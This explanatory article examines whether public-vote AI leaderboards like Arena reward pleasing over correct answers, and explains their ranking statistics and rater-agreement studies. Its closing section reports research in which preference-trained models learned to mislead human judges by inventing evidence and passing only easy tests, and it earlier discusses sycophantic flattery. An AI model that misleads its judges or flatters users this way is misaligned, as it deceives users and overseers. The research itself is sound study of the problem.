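# Do human-preference arenas such as Chatbot Arena reward pleasing answers over capable ones?

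## What is a human-preference arena, and what is it accused of?

A human-preference arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site combines these votes into a ranking. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. It began with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they remain its main focus.

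Researchers have since applied the format to narrower fields. *DSArena* (2026), a paper that introduces an arena for data-science reports, lists two earlier ones: Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code completions in their own editor, and SciArena, where voters compare long answers grounded in the scientific literature. Yupp, the only start-up besides Arena that let a crowd choose between models, closed in March 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Most arguments about what preference votes measure are therefore about Arena.

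### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor enters any prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep talking to both models before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena's voters change over time, lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. A vote for A or B is decisive because it names a winner. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the next prompt then goes to a newly drawn pair.

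Votes count towards the ranking only while the models are anonymous, because someone who knew that one answer came from a favourite company might vote for the company. According to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes votes from the site's "side by side" mode for the same reason, since visitors there choose two models by name. Models can also reveal their identity in conversation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the platform's methods, described a filter that removes conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Developers also enter private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model with code names, to see how the public responds to them.

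Visitors get no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that so many strangers would not apply one consistently, and that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one. Visitors don't have to explain their votes or check any facts before voting. In the platform's data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 exchanges and the average answer had 269 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 200 words, so most votes followed a single question and one fairly short answer from each model. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model uses the accumulated wins and losses to give each model a single number, its Arena score.

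### Why researchers built it

The founders belonged to LMSYS, a research group that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, traces to a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. In early 2023 the group released its own chatbot, Vicuna. New open chatbots were appearing every week, and nobody had a good way to rank them. The group had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to judge Vicuna. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that this offered no way to rate a growing field of models. They added that it is hard to write a program that grades answers to open-ended requests.

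The usual alternative was a fixed test, or static benchmark, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Chiang and colleagues objected that such tests become contaminated over time, as the questions end up in the text on which developers train their models, so a high score may reflect memorization. They also objected that a test with an answer key can't assess tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing a wedding speech or replying to an awkward email from a landlord.

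These objections call for different remedies, and the founders adopted both at once. Leakage can be addressed with fresh questions that still have answer keys, and Chiang and colleagues mentioned weekly programming contests as a source of them. Only open-ended requests require a human judge. Arena took fresh questions from its visitors and had the same visitors judge the answers, even when the answers could be checked against a key. Fresh questions make memorising hard, and LMArena reported in June 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were new. The dispute is about using visitors as judges.

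### Growth and changes of name

Zheng and colleagues published the first ranking on 3 May 2023. It covered nine models and used 4,700 votes collected over about a week. Vicuna, the group's own model, came first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The users wrote in over 100 languages, though 77% of conversations were in English.

In September 2024 the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 Arena counted more than 3 million votes and 400 public models. The same month, the Berkeley researchers who ran the site formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. On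 28 January 2026 the company dropped the "LM" because the site by then tested much besides language models, and Arena put its audience at more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

It has grown quickly since. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months*, a note to users. By October the company said it had tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The 82 million votes cover the whole platform, which also has rankings for image generation, video, web design and search, among others. The text ranking, which is what most people mean by "the Arena leaderboard", had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

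### Who relies on the ranking

The Next Web observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they announce new models. Since September 2025, Arena has also sold model makers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users received particular models, and by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena says on its *How It Works* page that it also shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models. Votes can therefore affect future models as well as the rankings of current ones, and any systematic error in the votes could affect both.

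MIT's *Study* (2026), a news item about research on ranking platforms, describes a firm that wants an LLM to summarise sales reports or sort customer inquiries and must choose from hundreds of candidates, each with dozens of variations. To save time, such firms often turn to a site that has gathered other users' verdicts. Journalists use the rankings to track which models are ahead. *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation*, from Sherwood News, says the table is enough for anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down" among AI models, and likens the voting to a blind taste test.

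A firm that picks a model by its arena ranking usually wants capability, meaning how well the model does tasks whose results someone can check, whether or not a reader likes the answer. For example, someone can check whether a program runs without crashing, or whether a summary of a sales report has the right totals. Whether arena votes can stand in for such checks depends on why people vote as they do.

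### What a vote might reflect

In a hypothetical battle, a visitor says a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. Model A answers $100, because $80 is 80% of the full price. Model B calls this a great question, shows its working under two bold headings, and wrongly answers $96 by adding 20% of $80 to the sale price. It ends with a tip about seasonal sales and an offer of more help.

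Taking 20% off $96 leaves $76.80, so only Model A's answer is correct. Correctness here does not depend on who reads the answer.

Usefulness is how much an answer helps a particular person with what they came for, so it varies from person to person. A shopper wants the figure, and Model A gives it in one line. A pupil revising percentages wants a method she can repeat, and might get little from one short sentence, even a correct one. If Model B's working had been sound, she would have had good reason to prefer its longer answer, so preferring longer answers isn't in itself a sign of careless voting. The person asking is often the best judge of usefulness, though perhaps not when they vote. If the pupil uses Model B's method in an exam, she finds out how well it works weeks after voting.

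An answer can also win votes by being pleasant to read. Model B's answer is friendly and tidy, and its length suggests effort. An answer with these qualities may or may not be correct or useful, which makes the vote hard to interpret. The site records which answer won, and a win for charm adds as much to a model's score as a win for accuracy. The jacket question is an easy case because a doubtful visitor can redo the sum. But people also ask about things they don't know, and someone with a question about tenancy law may have little to judge by except the manner of the two answers.

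Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a more specific fault than a pleasing manner. If the visitor had added "I make it $96, is that right?" and a model had said yes to please him, that would be sycophancy, even in a curt reply with no formatting. In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became so effusive that the company had to correct it. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced a reply from that episode in which the model praised a business plan for selling excrement and called one of the proposed products "pure genius".

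### The accusation and the defence

The accusation is that voters favour answers they enjoy reading, so the ranking does not measure capability, although the industry treats it as if it does. Surge AI, which sells human judgements of AI output and competes with Arena for developers' money, has made the charge most bluntly, saying that voters do not check facts and that confidence, length and formatting win. In one of the battles it picked out as evidence, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. (The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, the other 117.) Critics with less at stake have made milder versions of the charge. Willison thought that some traits that appeal to Arena's voters, such as bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, may have little to do with the quality of the underlying model. The engineer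 Sean Goedecke argued that a person who asks a question only to compare two replies can be fooled by padding, whereas a person with code to debug will settle on whichever model fixes it soonest.

Arena's defenders argue that people's preferences are worth measuring and that fixed tests cannot measure them. In LMArena's funding announcement of January 2026, Angelopoulos said that the real utility of AI shows only when real people use it. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no single correct answer, and for a condolence letter or a plan for a difficult conversation, tone and clarity are a large part of a good answer. Angelopoulos has also compared the votes to democratic participation, a way for ordinary people to steer AI towards their own values. To critics who suspected that developers could climb the table without making better models, Arena replied in 2025 that any more than trivial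 gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. Chiang and colleagues also reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and if that holds generally, answers like Model B's should not win very often.

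## How do votes become a ranking?

Arena can't rank models fairly by counting their wins, because models face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its battles against weak systems may be worse than one that wins 45% against the leaders. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, accounts for the strength of each opponent.

### The Bradley–Terry model

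The method predicts a battle from the difference between the two competitors' strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it, so an upset is always possible. The odds of A winning are e^(a − b) to 1, which means that each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor.

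Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Arena estimates each model's strength from the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the calculation. Each battle becomes a row of numbers with one slot per model: +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. With three models A, B and C, a battle with A on the left and C on the right is (1, 0, −1). Multiplying each slot by that model's strength and adding the results gives a − c, the difference used in the formula. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost.

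A logistic regression then finds the strengths that make the recorded outcomes least surprising. Each battle adds a penalty, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the strengths gave to what actually happened. If the favourite had an 80% chance and won, the penalty is 0.22. If it lost, the penalty is 1.61. In symbols, the fitted strengths are the list β that minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(σ(X·β), Y)

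where n is the number of battles, X is a battle's row, Y is its outcome, σ is the logistic formula above and ℓ is the penalty. One calculation yields every strength at once, so a vote between A and B also affects the estimate for C if C has met either of them. Arena can add further columns to the rows, for instance for differences in length and formatting.

### From strengths to Arena scores

Fitted strengths are small decimals, and Arena stretches them onto the Elo scale that chess players use. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, write the conversion as

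score = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

so that one unit of strength is worth about 174 points. The win probability in terms of scores is then 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)), and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The 1500 is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the gap between any two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform chose its own constant so that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, scored 1,114. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic".

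The points scale affects how large a lead looks. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text, with 1,527 points. The table converts some point leads into the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, counting a tie as half a win.

| Lead | Example | Odds | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
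| 24 points | Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Opus 4.6 (High), in seventh | 1.15 to 1 | 53.4% |
| 100 points | | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 222 points | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 3.59 to 1 | 78.2% |
| 400 points | | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

In a thousand battles between the top two models, the leader should win about 510. Even the small IBM model, rated more than 200 points below the leader, should get over a fifth of the votes against it.

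### Why Arena gave up match-by-match updates

When the site opened it borrowed the chess procedure as well as the chess scale. After each battle it adjusted both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. The final ratings also depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 with K at 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset and moves the ratings by 17.5 points, so B finishes about 3 points ahead even though their records are identical.

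Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023 that this suits language models badly, because most models stay the same after release. The platform also holds the full history of battles, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time. They had tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results, which steadied the scores but made the margins of error too wide. The Bradley–Terry fit uses the same win formula as Elo but treats all battles alike, regardless of when they took place.

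The drawback is that the method assumes each model stays the same. Companies can change the model behind a public name without telling anyone, so the platform tries to identify specific versions and lists them separately.

### Three models by hand

In an invented example of the regression, models A, B and C meet in pairs, with 15 battles per pair. A beats both B and C by 11 to 4, and B beats C by 11 to 4, so A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8.

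At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. B won exactly half its battles, and the records of A and C mirror each other, so B must sit midway between them. Call the odds that A beats B r to 1. The odds that B beats C are then also r to 1, and the odds that A beats C are r × r to 1. A's predicted wins are

15 × r/(r + 1) + 15 × r²/(r² + 1)

If r = 1.5, A's expected wins are 9 + 10.4 = 19.4, which is too few. If r = 3, they are 11.25 + 13.5 = 24.75, which is too many. If r = 2, they are 10 + 12 = 22, which matches A's actual total. Odds of two to one correspond to a 120-point gap, so if B's score is 1,500, A's is 1,620 and C's is 1,380.

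| Pair | Recorded result | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–4 | 10–5 |
| B against C | 11–4 | 10–5 |
| A against C | 11–4 | 12–3 |

The fit matches every model's total but no individual result. If a single scale places A above B and B above C, it must place A further above C than above B. The votes did not follow this pattern, so the regression produced a compromise between the conflicting results.

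### Ties and "both are bad"

The formula accepts only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half of each. This pulls the two models' scores closer together, because the stronger model was expected to win more than half the time. Huang and colleagues explain that each decisive vote enters the regression as two battles with the same result, and each tie enters as one win and one loss.

Chiang and colleagues describe "both are bad", like "tie", as an option for visitors who can't choose between two answers. The scores are based only on differences between models, so neither vote lets them reflect whether both answers were excellent or both were useless. If every model became worse and visitors kept pressing "both are bad", the scores would not fall together.

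Treating a tie as a sign of equal strength is doubtful. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 battles from Arena's text, search and vision sections, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. When they did not update the ratings after a draw, the Bradley–Terry predictions improved by a relative 1% or so, even though they were still predicting draws as well as wins. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not improve the predictions in this way.

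The gain is small, and either way the Bradley–Terry ratings correctly predicted the winner of only about 61% of decisive text battles. To study where draws come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a draw. The jacket question fits this pattern, because if both models answer $100, the visitor has little reason to choose between them. The most subjective prompts produced more decisive votes than average. If GPT-4.1 judged the prompts well, the questions that separate models on Arena therefore lean somewhat towards matters of taste.

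Arena also publishes a version of the ranking that excludes ties. In the version for 18 November 2026, this removed about a quarter of the votes and widened the gaps between models. The leader was 23 points ahead of the sixth-placed model in the main ranking that week and 28 points ahead without ties. Its expected share of the votes against that model was 53.3% with ties split between the two and 54.0% with ties excluded.

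### Which models meet, and how much each battle counts

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favoured the pairs that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the pairwise win rates to the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, describes a simpler policy. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones get extra battles. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears in the table.

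Uneven pairing would distort the scores if Arena didn't correct for it. Suppose A and C in the invented example met 150 times instead of 15, and A still won 11 in every 15. The regression would then mostly fit that one pair, and the gap between A and C would shrink from 241 points to 185, although no model's win rate against any other had changed. Arena corrects for this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pairing occurs. Each battle between A and C would count for a tenth as much, and the gap would return to 241.

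Weighting votes does not make up for missing ones. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers who compared ranking systems found Bradley–Terry accurate only when each model had an equal number of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. They preferred Glicko, a rating system related to Elo and common in e-sports. In July 2025, the month the article was published, Arena introduced an improved version of its weighting and accepted wider margins of error as a result.

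Arena also discards some votes before computing the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a cap on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. The filter that protects the models' anonymity affects less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

### Votes from direct chats

Until 2026 the votes behind the ranking came from visitors who had chosen to watch a battle. Visitors can also chat directly with one model they choose, and in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it started counting the votes from these battles, including those collected since March.

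Unlike the old votes, the new direct-chat votes come partway through a conversation. Their prompts also tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena ignores skips, so every direct-chat vote it counts picks a winner.

Arena found two biases in the votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. If the models' positions are random, the first bias mostly adds noise. The second is more serious because it helps companies whose models people already choose to chat with.

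For its text, vision, search and document rankings, Arena corrected for both in the regression by adding one column that marks direct-chat battles and another that marks a shared company. The fit then estimates the effect of each circumstance separately from the models' strengths. Even small biases matter. If the left-hand answer won 52% of the time between equal models, being on the left would be worth 14 points, twice the gap between first and second place in November.

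The company column may remove real preferences as well as bias. Someone who has been chatting with a Claude model may favour the next Claude answer because its manner is familiar, or because they chose Claude for qualities they value, and the votes look the same in both cases.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

A score comes from a sample of votes, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Until July 2025, Arena measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing battles at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, and refitting the scores to see how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals with much less computing. The code is public as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, whose worked example produces 95% intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected new votes and calculated an interval each time, about 95%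 of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited supply of similar votes would give.

More votes make the interval around a score narrower. In a mid-November table from Arena, the leader had 1,526 points, give or take 10, from 4,273 votes. An Anthropic model in sixth place had 1,503, give or take 3, from 84,375 votes. These margins cover only sampling error. If voters consistently favour long answers, collecting a million more votes will make the estimate of that preference more precise without removing its effect on the scores.

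Since November 2025 Arena has shown two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place when Arena sorts the scores, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the intervals allow, and Arena defines the two ends as follows:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest
- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest

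The mid-November leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval lay wholly above 1,536, so the leader's best rank was 1. Two other models' intervals reached above 1,516, to 1,527 and 1,517, so the leader's worst rank was 3. The second-placed model also had a spread of 1 to 3, and the third-placed model, from Meta, had a spread of 1 to 8, so any of the three could have been the true leader.

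The rule is cautious because it compares the low end of one model's spread with the high end of every rival's. The first-place model led the third by 15 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points, so a direct comparison would favour the leader even though the two spreads overlap.

### How two votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking differently, by asking how few votes they would have to delete to change it. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores in full to check the result.

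In an older public release of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to move GPT-4-0125-preview out of first place and put GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier release of the same OpenAI model, there instead. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. The two votes that decided first place were both upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset has a large effect on the fitted strengths because those strengths made it so unlikely.

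The result is easy to overstate because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Deleting two at random would almost never matter. The top two models were also nearly level, and a rank spread would already show that first place was uncertain. But the researchers also found cases where the intervals showed a single leader and a small deletion ended its sole lead.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other data. Deleting 28 of 29,845 votes changed first place in Arena's vision section, and deleting 61 of 24,469 did so in its search section. For MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, it took 92 deletions out of 3,355. The researchers attribute this greater stability to the experts and the questions. Larger gaps between scores probably helped too, since MT-bench compared only six models and the researchers found that close scores flip more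 easily. Rankings in professional basketball were also fragile, despite the sport's clear rules. Removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

### What the score leaves out

A score of 1,527 has no meaning by itself, because the scale has no natural zero. It can only be used to predict how a model should fare against the others in the table. If every model gave the same wrong answer to the jacket question, $96, the regression could still rank them by how pleasing voters found their answers. The intervals could be narrow, and nothing in the ranking would show that the answers were wrong.

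Placing models on a single line also hides patterns in the votes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 11 to 4. All three then have 15 wins, so the fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even contest for every pair, though none of the contests was close. The gap between two real models can also vary from task to task. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge an older GPT-4 against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. These figures are rough, with only 30 prompts per topic, but they correspond to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 23. For a pair like the two in the jacket battle, one accurate and terse and the other wordy and well formatted, LMSYS concedes that the answer to which is better is "not one dimensional", but the method still has to give each model a single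 score.

A model's score depends on who votes and what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts might not resemble ordinary work. It can also be hard to tell a change in a model from a change in the voters or their prompts. In 2023, when the platform's researchers first scored two releases of GPT-4 separately, the March release came out 49 points above the June release that replaced it. Voters might have preferred the older release, or the visitors and their prompts might have changed after it left the site. The researchers brought it back, and over 1,000 new votes it did as well as before, which suggests that voters did prefer it. Arena can't run that check for every model, and the mix of prompts keeps changing. The direct-chat votes added in May 2026 brought in more coding, so a model that programs well could gain points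 that month without having changed.

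## Do voters choose the correct answer?

### Votes compared with expert judgements

Arena's founders tested its voters in a 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues. They randomly picked 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model on the site, and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to Berkeley graduate students, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table shows how often two judges agreed.

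| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers thought the experts disagreed mostly because some prompts had no true answer. They thought the crowd did somewhat worse than the experts mainly because voters missed factual errors.

These percentages overstate how well the judges agreed on individual answers, because one model was much stronger. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins and expert 1 gave it 89.4%. Two judges voting at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd and expert 1 did. In the other three comparisons, the crowd agreed with the experts 5 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and the two experts agreed with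 each other 11 and 4 points more often. This rough calculation, which ignores ties, suggests that the crowd and the experts agreed much more on which model was better overall than on which answer was better in a given battle.

The crowd also underestimated the gap between the models. Its 81.2% corresponds to a lead of about 250 Elo points over Llama-2-13B, while the experts' verdicts correspond to leads of about 330 and 370.

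Later checks gave lower figures. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a section of the site for models that search the web and cite what they find. Three experts judged 100 battles there and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers expected some disagreement, since only the person who typed a prompt knows what they wanted from it.

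Surge AI, which sells expert labelling, reported reviewing 500 Arena votes and disagreeing with 52% of them. In one battle, voters compared answers about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer had Dorothy say it on first seeing the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly had her say it on arriving in Oz.

Surge did not explain how it chose the votes, how many of the prompts had a checkable answer, or how it treated ties. If its markers picked only A or B, random votes would have produced 50% disagreement, so voters would have done slightly worse than chance. No other study found a similar result. Surge's examples are good evidence that voters sometimes reward a false answer, but its percentage is weak evidence of how often they do.

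### When only one answer is right

Experts can also be mistaken or have different tastes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, avoided this problem by selecting battles with a definite right answer. They started with 135,634 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025, of which 8,035 concerned mathematics. They used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 prompts with a single verifiable answer. They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash grade both answers in each battle, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two graders agreed.

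In 23% of these battles, or roughly 490, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters picked the right one 74% of the time, and otherwise picked the wrong one or neither. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Some visitors evidently don't check the arithmetic in discount problems like the jacket question, though any of them could.

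Both answers were right in another 67% of the battles, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. Such votes can be reasonable, because one correct answer can explain the method better than another. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the style of the answers and found that about half of the winners were concise and about half were elaborate, so a preference for one of these styles doesn't explain the choices. Votes are harder to justify in the more than 1,000 battles where the whole prompt was a greeting such as "hi there", and voters named a winner in 79% of those.

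Voters chose the only right answer in about 17 of every 100 of these maths battles, and chose between two right answers in about 38.

An invented example shows how this affects scores. Suppose model X gets 80% of maths questions right and model Y gets 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only X will be right in 24% of battles, and only Y in 14%. Suppose also that voters are equally likely to choose either model in the other battles.

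- If voters always spot the right answer, X wins 55% of the time and leads by 35 points.
- If they choose it 74% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, X wins 52.4% of the time and leads by 17 points.
- If they also like Y's manner, and it wins 54% of the battles where both are right or both are wrong, X's lead disappears.

If voters' mistakes fall evenly on both models, the gap halves but X stays ahead. X loses its lead only if voters share a preference for Y's style, and even quite a small preference can be enough.

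### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used answers with deliberate errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, which excluded maths, coding and creative writing. Six versions had about 100 words and six had about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing seriousness, and two were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the art of "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

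The judges were 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They saw every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each verdict. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the researchers call experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji then gave each version an Elo rating, as if it were a model.

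| Version of the answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

The crowd rated answers with several major factual errors 66 points below the full-length correct answer, those with bad grammar 76 points below and short ones 121 points below. By these ratings, a long answer with several major errors should beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts took off 270 points for major errors, 133 for brevity and 54 for bad grammar. Neither group took off much for a single minor error.

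These experts were educated readers, not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Their ratings suggest that careful people can notice serious errors in everyday topics, and that the crowd mostly didn't look for them or didn't care. The expert ratings are uncertain, though, because some versions appeared in only about 28 of the experts' comparisons. The two groups hardly agreed on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

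Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a much better judge of factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd's judgements. So having to cover everything in one vote does not fully explain the crowd's difficulty.

Arena's visitors may do better than these workers, because they ask their own questions and may care about the answers. But nobody pays them, and they don't have to wait 20 seconds.

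### Citations that don't support the claim

A reader who does not want to check a claim may trust an answer because it cites sources. Miroyan and colleagues tested this with 12,652 votes they collected from the search section between March and May 2025. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry regression and found that answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer ones.

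The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the answers' claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into separate claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to the regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so an increase of one unit on the study's normalised scale multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.34 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

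The irrelevant citations often looked plausible. Some linked to pages on a related topic, and others accompanied claims that differed slightly from the source. A voter would have to open the link and read the page to notice the problem.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have rewarded the thoroughness, so the result does not prove that adding an irrelevant link would win votes. But if many voters had opened the links, sound citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

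### What happens when models learn from approval

If people approve of convincing errors, a model trained to win approval may learn to make them. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

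Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes to train Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge whether the model had chosen correctly. The judges had three minutes and the full passage, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. They assessed the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

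After the model was trained, judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but its answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. The judges' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, close to what guessing would give. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, by selecting favorable evidence, inventing evidence, or building consistent arguments for false conclusions.

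A second experiment used programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. The training reward came from tests, not Arena votes. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because the researchers had found that people tend to check code with a couple of simple tests. After training, approval rose by 14.3 points and correctness again barely changed. The students accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often.

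Both experiments used models that are very small by current standards, and three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully. They show that training on approval can produce persuasive errors, but not how often it does so in today's leading models.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) describes how developers now supplement human feedback in training with rewards that a program calculates by checking the answer, mainly in maths and coding. A persuasive wrong answer to a maths problem earns no reward from such a check. The incentive to persuade remains for questions that no program can mark, such as whether a summary of a long report is fair.

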